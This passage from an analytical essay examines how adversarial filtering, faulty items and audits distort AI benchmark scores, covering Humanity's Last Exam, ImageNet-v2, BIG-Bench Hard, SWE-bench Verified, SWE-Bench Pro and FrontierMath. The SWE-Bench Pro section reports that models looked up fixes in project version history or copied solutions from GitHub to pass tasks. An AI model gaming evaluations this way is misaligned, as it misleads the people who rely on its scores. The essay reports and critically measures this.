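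A different model's score on the filtered test depends on how much it finds the same items hard. Suppose the new model's success chances have the same average and spread as the old model's, with a = b = 0.5. Let r be the correlation between the two models' chances across items. On items the old model failed once, the new model's expected score is 50% minus 25r points. That is 25% if its chances match the old model's on every item, 37.5% if r is 0.5, and 50% if the chances are unrelated. The fair starting point for measuring progress is the old model's score on a fresh run of the finished test, not the zero it got during filtering.

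Failures by the strongest current models seem especially likely to be due to chance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam, grouped in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but on average they succeeded on all four prompts in only 85.8% of families. If their failures had been concentrated in a few families that they always got wrong, that figure would have been around 97%. Failures scattered at random would give about 0.97⁴, or 89%, which is much closer. Some of the scattered failures may reflect a consistent weakness on one wording rather than chance, but a filter based on single failures would collect both kinds. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit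 everyday questions that today's models get wrong. Unless someone reruns each submission several times, many of those questions will probably turn out to be easier than they looked.

### How noisy selection distorted a rebuilt ImageNet

Regression to the mean has also affected scores on ImageNet, though there it lowered them. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether image classifiers had merely adapted to the old one. They followed the original procedure closely, but models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues had selected the images.

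Recht and colleagues wanted the new pictures to be as easy to recognise as the old ones, so they chose pictures from the photo site Flickr whose *selection frequencies* matched those in ImageNet. A picture's selection frequency is the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it matched its label. With only about ten workers per picture, chance affected every measurement. Flickr also had far more confusing or mislabelled pictures than ImageNet, which had already been filtered once. A Flickr picture with a high selection frequency was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency to be a mediocre one that scored well by chance.

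Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins from two piles, one of fair coins and one of coins rigged to always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time. No analysis of those ten flips could distinguish these fair coins from the rigged ones, but ten more flips would.

They also work out a simplified case in which true selection frequencies follow Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet and Beta(α, β) on Flickr. Matching with n workers per picture then produces a new set in which a share n/(n + α + β) follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set would be no better than unfiltered pictures.

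Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 fresh judgments per picture. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original pictures and 73% for the ImageNet-v2 pictures. The new measurements reversed the order, with 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remain unexplained, so noisy selection would account for about 70% of it. That share depends on their statistical model. A cruder correction left 4.6 points unexplained, and simply using the new measurements left 5.7. But the effect also appears in Recht and colleagues' data, where matching with five judgments per picture instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14.

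The pictures in ImageNet-v2 were selected because they looked easy, and they turned out harder than they looked. Adversarial filtering selects items that look hard, so the same mechanism makes them turn out easier. The 70% figure doesn't apply to filtered language-model benchmarks, because the luck in ImageNet-v2 was in human judgments, while the luck in these benchmarks is in the models' answers and the grading. ImageNet-v2 still shows that selection can shift scores by several points without any intended bias, and that the shift can't be detected from the data used for the selection.

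### A narrow band of difficulty

Suppose a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty d with probability Φ(θ − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It then has an even chance on an item at its own level and an 84% chance on one that is a unit easier. Suppose also that item difficulties are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The model solves a randomly chosen item if θ is greater than the item's difficulty plus a random disturbance of variance 1. That sum is normal with mean m and variance 1 + s², so the expected score is

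Φ((θ − m)/√(1 + s²)).

The expression inside the outer brackets is −1.28 at a score of 10% and +1.28 at a score of 90%. Ability therefore has to rise by 2.56 × √(1 + s²) units to move the score from 10% to 90%, which is about 8.1 units when s = 3 and about 2.9 when s = 0.5. These values of s are invented for illustration, like the numbers in the retest calculation.

The table shows it applied to two tests. The broad test has mean difficulty 0 and s = 3, and the hard test has mean difficulty 3 and s = 0.5.

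| Ability | Broad test | Hard, narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 9% |
| 3 | 83% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 92% | 91% |

As ability rises from 1.5 to 4.5, the score increases by 24 points on the broad test and 82 on the narrow one. The narrow test understates earlier progress. The first 1.5 units of improvement raise its score by less than nine points, compared with 18 on the broad test.

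Filtering tends to narrow the band of difficulty. Keeping only the harder half of a normal spread with s = 3 reduces its standard deviation to 1.8, and raising a score from 10% to 90% then takes just over 5 units instead of 8.1. If reviewers also discard questions that experts can't answer, they cut off the top of the range as well. But the band may still be wide, because the items that today's models fail can range from slightly out of reach to far beyond them. Launch scores don't show how wide it is, because a model scores zero on all of these items.

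### What step-by-step prompting did to BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that by 2022 the best models had beaten the average human rater on 65% of them. Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard from the remaining tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline or an answer format that was awkward to score. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average rater, which left 23. *Chain of Code* (2023) describes these tasks as ranging from recommending films to multi-step arithmetic.

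The models had failed these tasks when asked for the answer directly. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues tried *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the prompt includes worked examples and the model writes out its steps before answering. They report that with it, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

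Chance variation on retesting explains little of this jump. The filter selected whole tasks, and even the smallest task allowed, with 103 examples, has a standard error of at most 5 points, so luck could lift a task above the human baseline only if it was already close. No one had retrained the models either. The filter had selected tasks that models failed *when answering directly*, and many of those tasks shared one obstacle, the need to work through intermediate steps.

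The choice of tasks made a large gain from chain-of-thought prompting more likely. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that the method helps most when a large model faces a challenging multi-step task on which increasing model size has brought little gain. Tasks on which the best models still trail people may well fit that description. A low score on BIG-Bench Hard was therefore good evidence that models answering directly were weak at these tasks, but it didn't show how long the weakness would last.

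The tasks also seem to have been only slightly too hard for the models of the time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder replacement, notes that most of the problems need only a few steps of reasoning because their writers had aimed them at those models. Some also had shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands. These findings suggest that the tasks fell within a narrow band of difficulty, and they don't depend on assuming a bell curve.

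### The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam

After finishing Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues retested four of the six models they had used to filter its questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They attribute these scores to noise, because a model can sometimes correctly answer a question it missed before, and its luck on multiple-choice questions varies. They left such questions in instead of filtering again until the scores reached zero. They also say that these models' true floor remains an open question and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

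If six interchangeable models with a = b = 0.5 had all failed every item once, they would score 0.5/7, or 7%, on a retest. The match with o1's 8.0% is a coincidence, but regression to the mean alone could produce a score of this size. Phan and colleagues ran the exam at temperature 0 on models that allowed it, and o1 did not. That may be one reason o1 correctly answered more of the items it had previously failed than the other three models did, although it was also the strongest of the four.

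About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. If all of these had exactly five, random guessing on them alone would score 4.8 points, more than GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini scored on the entire exam. One likely reason is that the filter favoured questions with a wrong option that these models tended to choose, which would make them do worse than random guessing.

Better grading can also add a few points. According to the instructions to reviewers, the automatic marking during filtering sometimes rejected right answers. If a question passed the filter because a right answer was marked wrong, models can score on it once the marking improves. Phan and colleagues used a different model, o3-mini, to mark the final results.

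### Two score histories

The best score on the official Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard rose from 25.3% in the August 2025 copy to 54.8% (±1.9 points) in November 2026. Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers information for up to half an hour before it answers. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the record in February 2026 was 48.4%.

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. The best score on launch day was 6.25% (3 of the 48), according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a record of 13% (6 of the 48). In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and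 removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 were private, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Benchmark and date | Best score | Item set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | 8.3% (o1) | First version, 3,000 questions | Live Science |
| Same model, rescored | 8.0% (o1) | **Changed:** final version, 2,500 questions | Phan and colleagues |
| February 2025 | 26.6% (deep research) | First version | Fortune |
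| August 2025 | 25.3% | Final version | Phan and colleagues (leaderboard) |
| February 2026 | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | Not stated | Live Science |
| November 2026 | 54.8% | Final version | Phan and colleagues (leaderboard) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | 6.25% (o4-mini) | Original, 48 private problems | Manifold |
| Later in 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Original | Epoch AI |
| From June 2026 | Not comparable with scores on the original | **Changed:** version 2, 41 private problems | Epoch AI |

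The testing conditions differ too. Deep research could look things up, which may be why its score in February 2025 was slightly higher than the leaderboard's best in August. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so each is worth 2.1 points and small gaps mean little. GPT-5 Pro set its record by one problem, which Epoch AI notes was not statistically significant.

Phan and colleagues considered it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the record was still below that in February 2026. Later scores will be harder to compare because the questions are changing again. On 17 September 2026, the organisers updated HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the exam, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back, so an unchanged model could score lower on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original exam as a legacy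 test and uses a variant called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

### How much of each rise selection can explain

On Humanity's Last Exam, the retest effect for the models used in the filter is at most about 8 points, even if o1's entire launch score came from questions it had missed by chance during filtering. The 8.0% starting score already includes those points, so they can't explain the 47-point climb to 54.8%. Later models could have gained extra points because they fail on different questions from the filter models. That gain also looks small, since models that weren't used in the filter showed no consistent advantage at launch.

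The leaderboard scores don't show how much improvement those 47 points represent, because that depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. In the formula for the difficulty band, going from 8.0% to 54.8% takes 1.5 × √(1 + s²) units of ability. That is 1.7 units if the questions are close together in difficulty (s = 0.5) and 4.8 if they are widely spread (s = 3). On a broad test where o1 would have scored 50%, the smaller gain would raise the score to about 71% and the larger one to about 94%. Faulty questions add to the uncertainty by holding down the top scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found average gains of 7 to 10 points on a corrected set.

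The rise from 6.25% to 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is too small to divide up in this way. The gain from three solved problems to six is about one standard error of the difference, so chance alone could explain it. If the gain is real, the formula requires an ability increase of about 0.4 units when s = 0.5 and 1.2 units when s = 3. Scores on the June 2026 version aren't directly comparable with these earlier ones, because the corrections and removals alone could raise or lower a model's score.

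Greater ability doesn't account for all of the rise in scores that selection leaves unexplained. OpenAI has exclusive access to some of FrontierMath's problems, and o4-mini and GPT-5 Pro are both OpenAI models. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have been public since January 2025, so later models may have been trained on some of them. Scores on the organisers' private questions could show whether this happened, but the leaderboard doesn't report them.

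## Faulty items among the hardest, and what removing them does

Many of a strong model's remaining failures on a benchmark may come from faulty items rather than from limits in its ability. As a model improves, it fails fewer sound items but still fails most items that have a wrong answer key or an unfair test. Faulty items therefore make up a growing share of its failures.

### Why faults concentrate among the failures

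Let e be the share of faulty items in a benchmark and f the share of sound items that a model fails, and suppose it fails every faulty item. Its failures then consist of a share e of all items, which are faulty, and a share (1 − e)f, which are sound. The proportion of its failures that are faulty is

e / (e + (1 − e)f).

The table applies this to a benchmark in which 5% of the items are faulty.

| Share of sound items the model fails (f) | Overall score | Faulty share of its failures |
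|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 72% |

The benchmark is the same in all three rows, but an auditor would find mostly real difficulties among the weakest model's failures and mostly mistakes by the benchmark's makers among the strongest model's.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole benchmark built by adversarial filtering. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 questions out of some 70,000 attempts stumped the models. If 5% of the attempts had contained a fault that made every model fail, 3,500 of those 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have been faulty. The attempts included revisions, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how filtering can turn a small fault rate among submissions into a large one. This may partly explain why annotators agreed less on items that survived stronger filters.

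Models do pass some faulty items. *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, reports that seven models scored between 8% and 20% on questions whose text or answer later needed correcting. If a model passes a share g of the faulty items, e(1 − g) replaces e in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. With g = 20%, the 72% in the last row falls to 68%, so faulty items are still concentrated among the hardest.

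### How SWE-bench went from 1,699 reviewed tasks to 500

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a user's description of a problem (an *issue*) and the code from before the fix, and it writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. To succeed, the patch must pass all the hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that existing features still work.

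The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them. In one scikit-learn task, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. About 539 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

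The review removed many hard tasks along with the ambiguous ones. The reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks, or about 377 of the 1,699, would take an experienced developer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, yet the final set has only 45. The review kept about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

Long tasks may really have been faulty more often, since a bigger change can be written in more ways and a test written for one version will reject more of the others. But the reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the projects, and some may have called a task vague because they found it hard. Such misjudgments would have had more effect because one complaint from three reviewers was enough to remove a task. OpenAI says the filter was probably overzealous.

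GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the Verified set. To find out whether the new set was merely easier, OpenAI compared scores within bands of estimated difficulty. A larger share of short tasks alone would have left the scores within each band unchanged, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the review removed impossible tasks rather than difficult ones. The increase is good evidence that unfair tests had been holding scores down on the short tasks. The evidence is much weaker for the long tasks, because there are only 45 of them and because removing the hardest tasks within a band would also raise its score.

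The two totals can be used to estimate roughly how many of the removed tasks GPT-4o could solve. If it would have solved 16% of the 1,699 tasks reviewed, or about 272, and 33.2% of the 539 that OpenAI kept, or about 179, then the other 93 were among the 1,160 that OpenAI removed. GPT-4o could therefore solve about 8% of the removed tasks, a quarter of its rate on the tasks that were kept. The review mostly removed tasks that were close to impossible for GPT-4o, but it also removed some that the model could solve.

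### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limits or flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

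Forty-nine of the 82 had *over-strict tests*, hidden tests that require details the prompt never stated. OpenAI called these "narrow" tests at the time. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the issue was a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams work correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

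Another 26 tasks tested features that their descriptions left out. One, from the mathematics library SymPy, concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a in modular arithmetic. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0. The developers fixed that problem and two others in a single change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed on the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

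The figure of 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for the whole benchmark. Of the other 418 tasks, o3 struggled with only 56, or 13%, so faulty tasks were heavily overrepresented among the ones it found hard.

If no model could honestly pass the 82 tasks, the noise ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% would then leave 2.7 points of headroom instead of 19.1. The true ceiling could be a little higher, because a model might guess the name of a function, or lower, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. But o3 passed those 362 consistently, so unless it had memorised the answers, few of them can have tests that reject every correct solution.

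### When models solve "almost impossible" tasks

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Neither the issue nor the code contains the detail that the tests check for, so the model must have guessed it or learned it elsewhere. A lucky guess at a function name could plausibly explain one success, but luck is a less likely explanation for all 31. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the possibility that a parameter of that name was added around Django 4.1, which is information from the later release notes.

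An over-strict test can therefore help to reveal contamination. If the prompt omits a detail that the test requires, a model working only from the prompt would nearly always fail, so a pass suggests that it had seen the solution or something describing it. A pass on a sound task doesn't provide this evidence, because a memorised patch and one the model worked out itself would both pass.

OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the details, including the original fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited the new rule for valid usernames from one task when given only the task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the solutions,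 OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI published striking cases rather than a rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified anyway and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder cases.

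### SWE-Bench Pro and scores above the ceiling

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

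Many of the faults were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. But the audit also had a category for *low-coverage tests*, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. These faults raise scores, which is one reason a score can exceed the noise ceiling.

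| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Ceiling if models can pass none of them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks whose main fault is a low-coverage test | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling if models can pass those tasks | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The record of 80.3% is above every ceiling in the table. Even if the leading model passed every sound task and every task with a low-coverage test, it must also have passed about 26 to 37 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair. The reviewers may have judged some of these tasks too harshly, and the model may have guessed what others required or found the answers.

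The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that a model with ordinary command-line access could look up the fix in the project's version history or download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of the benchmark, but warns that other copies may still expose the fixes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the version history.

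The only available estimate of how much this mattered is second-hand. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the coding company Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these figures are right, tasks with looked-up fixes contributed 55 of the 87 points, but the model lost only 14 points when it could not look them up, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself. The lower score is also back under the more generous ceilings of 75% to 77%. However, Cursor sells its own coding models, so an independent replication would be useful.

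An independent reviewer warned against SWE-Bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. He checked 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supplied an email address. He suspected that the benchmark's makers had collected any code change that touched a test file, even where the developers had only adjusted old tests to fit the new code.

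OpenAI's reviewers also found lenient tests, but less often than this suggests. The gap may be due to the different ways the tasks were chosen. A task that unfairly rejects good patches causes odd failures that an automated filter can detect, whereas one that accepts bad patches looks easy. A random sample is equally likely to include either.

### What auditing only the failures does to a score

Suppose a model passes a share s of n items, and auditors delete k items that it failed. Its new score is s·n/(n − k), which is higher than s. Removing 82 sound items that the model fails would raise its score as much as removing 82 faulty ones, so a rise in the score after such an audit doesn't confirm that the deleted items were faulty.

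The record of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to about 404.5 of 500 tasks. If the leading model had solved none of the 82 faulty tasks, deleting them would raise its score to 404.5/418, or 97%. If it had solved 31 of them, the number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, deleting them would also remove those passes, and the score would be 373.5/418, or 89%. The same deletion could therefore make the benchmark look either nearly saturated or still quite useful, depending on how many faulty tasks the model had passed.

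Both figures also assume that all other passing solutions were correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on three coding tools' passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark itself runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original fix. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed the full suite.

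They then had a language model write new tests to find cases where a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix. The tests found differences in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. In one task, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a user created them in a certain mode. A tool called CodeStory turned off the check in that mode. Its patch passed, but SymPy would now accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and that this inflates the tools' scores by about 6 points.

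Applying that 11% to the record score changes the picture again.

| Faulty tasks the model had solved | All other passes correct | 11% of other passes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 82 | 97% | 86% |
| 31 of 82 | 89% | 80% |

The lowest figure is almost the same as the 80.9% that OpenAI started with. The 11% comes from older tools that solved just under 60% of the tasks, so it may not apply to the newest models, and the table's figures shouldn't be read as corrected scores. But they show that auditing only the failures can add 16 points to a score, and that auditing the passes as carefully might remove almost all of that gain.

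An audit of randomly chosen tasks covers both faults that make a task too hard and faults that make it too easy only if reviewers look for both. OpenAI's 2024 review used a random sample, but its rating scales covered only vague descriptions and tests that reject good solutions. Reviewers could report a test that was too easy to pass, but only in a free-form comment.

| Audit | What it examined | Finding | Faults it would tend to miss |
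|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% removed | Lenient tests |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% faulty | Lenient tests on tasks that o3 passed |
| Wang and colleagues | Patches that passed | About 11% wrong | Over-strict tests |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 broken | Anything the filter overlooked |

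A correct patch may also not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers judge more than whether the code works, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the tests graded the patch wrongly. METR notes that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The result limits what can be inferred about usefulness from a SWE-bench score, and deleting faulty tasks would not remove that limit.

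### Repairing FrontierMath

Auditors can sometimes repair a faulty item, which removes the error and keeps a hard question in the benchmark. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath after underestimating the number of errors for some time. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI cited an error rate of 7% estimated at the benchmark's release, said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June after human review, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

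The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, weren't more likely to contain errors than the others. Of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5, so 43% had errors. Of the original 50 in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, or 38%. Errors in Tier 4 were much more likely to lead to removal, presumably because research-level problems are harder to repair. Faults concentrate among the items that models fail, which aren't necessarily the ones the makers rated most difficult.

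The corrections cast doubt on an earlier estimate of how many problems models couldn't solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled well over 100 runs by various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Together, the runs solved 165 of them, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited reruns would solve less than 70%. It subtracted its 10% allowance for errors from the remainder and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

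If 43% of the private problems had errors, however, about 124 were faulty, almost exactly the number that no model had solved. The match may be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes pass a flawed problem by reading it as its author intended, and some of the unsolved problems were surely sound and very hard. But the remaining 20% could easily have been mostly faulty problems, so it was poor evidence of a limit on the models' ability.

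Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. One-sidedness is less of a worry here than in software. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, which a model will rarely guess correctly, so few passes can be undeserved. Some still can be, since a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author.

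### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used a filter that selects for faulty questions, and the organisers told reviewers that they didn't have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the chemistry and biology questions when it tested its agents on them.

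FutureHouse then audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, expect it to be a solid, and leave it out when they list the noble gases found on Earth. FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered all 321 text-only questions in the two subjects and found support for about half of the answers. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

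The exam's makers commissioned their own expert review in response, using a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. In the revised paper, Phan and colleagues report an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. They add that such disagreement is common on complex health topics and in other expert-level benchmarks.

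That is a fair point about the size of the estimate, because a lone dissenter may be wrong, but it is less convincing as a defence of the questions. The organisers had asked for questions with one objectively correct answer, and a question that divides experts doesn't meet that requirement, even if the official answer is defensible. By either count, between a sixth and a third of the questions in these subjects can't fairly be marked right or wrong.

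*HLE-Verified* extends the audit to all 2,500 questions. A team at Alibaba had outside experts check each question, answer and worked solution, and compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several models. The team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise to settle them.

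More than 668 questions (27%) were sound, because many repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking. Most models gained about 8 to 10 points on the full set of text-only questions and 30 to 38 points on those with a corrected text or answer. Dividing the first gain by the second gives about 26% for most models, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had such a correction. If models could pass none of these in their original form, the noise ceiling would be about 74%, and the leaderboard record of 54.8% would be about 19 points below it, rather than 45 points below a ceiling of 100%. The actual ceiling is probably a little higher, since models did pass some faulty questions, unless many of the uncertain questions are also faulty.

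Once corrected, the faulty questions were easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on them, while its results imply about 40% on the questions that needed no correction to their text or answer. For Grok 4.1 the figures are 43% and 24%. Adversarial filtering would produce this pattern because it keeps questions that every model gets wrong. A sound question has to be hard to meet that test, but an easy one can meet it if its answer key is wrong. One of the repaired questions asks how often a language model will accept drafts when the same model writes and checks them. The correct rate is 100%, but the official answer was lower because the question's author had confused the theory with small rounding differences in hardware.

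Some of the gain could also come from wrong corrections. The Alibaba team used models to flag suspicious answers and suggest repairs. If its experts sometimes accepted a persuasive but wrong suggestion, models would score better on the "corrected" question because it matched their own mistake. The experts had the final say, and the team treated agreement among models as a hint rather than proof. A stricter test would have specialists answer a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

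The corrections raised the seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points, but no model overtook another. This matches what happened on FrontierMath and suggests that comparisons between models can remain valid despite many wrong answer keys, as long as the errors hurt all the models about equally. Wrong keys do distort estimates of headroom, because each one lowers the noise ceiling.

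## Replacing broad tests with harder and narrower ones

Correcting faulty items makes a benchmark's ceiling more accurate, but models can still reach it. When they do, someone usually builds a harder replacement. The history only partly supports the common complaint that each replacement covers less ground than its predecessor, and that a high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability. The successors to MMLU, the best-known academic exam, shifted heavily towards mathematics. But some successors accept more kinds of answer than the tests they replaced, and other recent benchmarks cover work that the exams left out.

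### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

GLUE (2018) had nine English-language tasks in which a model classified or rated a sentence or a pair of sentences. Within about a year, models had come close to its human baseline, and SuperGLUE (2019) replaced it with eight tasks. The new benchmark kept one inference task and a revised puzzle about what pronouns refer to. It dropped grammar, sentiment and paraphrase, and added questions about passages, causes and effects, and word meanings. Other researchers proposed about 30 tasks for it. The organisers rejected some because BERT already did well on them, and others because they had licensing problems or complex formats, or were too hard for untrained people.

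SuperGLUE therefore left out some skills that models already had. But it was broader than GLUE in other ways, because it added whole paragraphs and questions with more than one correct answer.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

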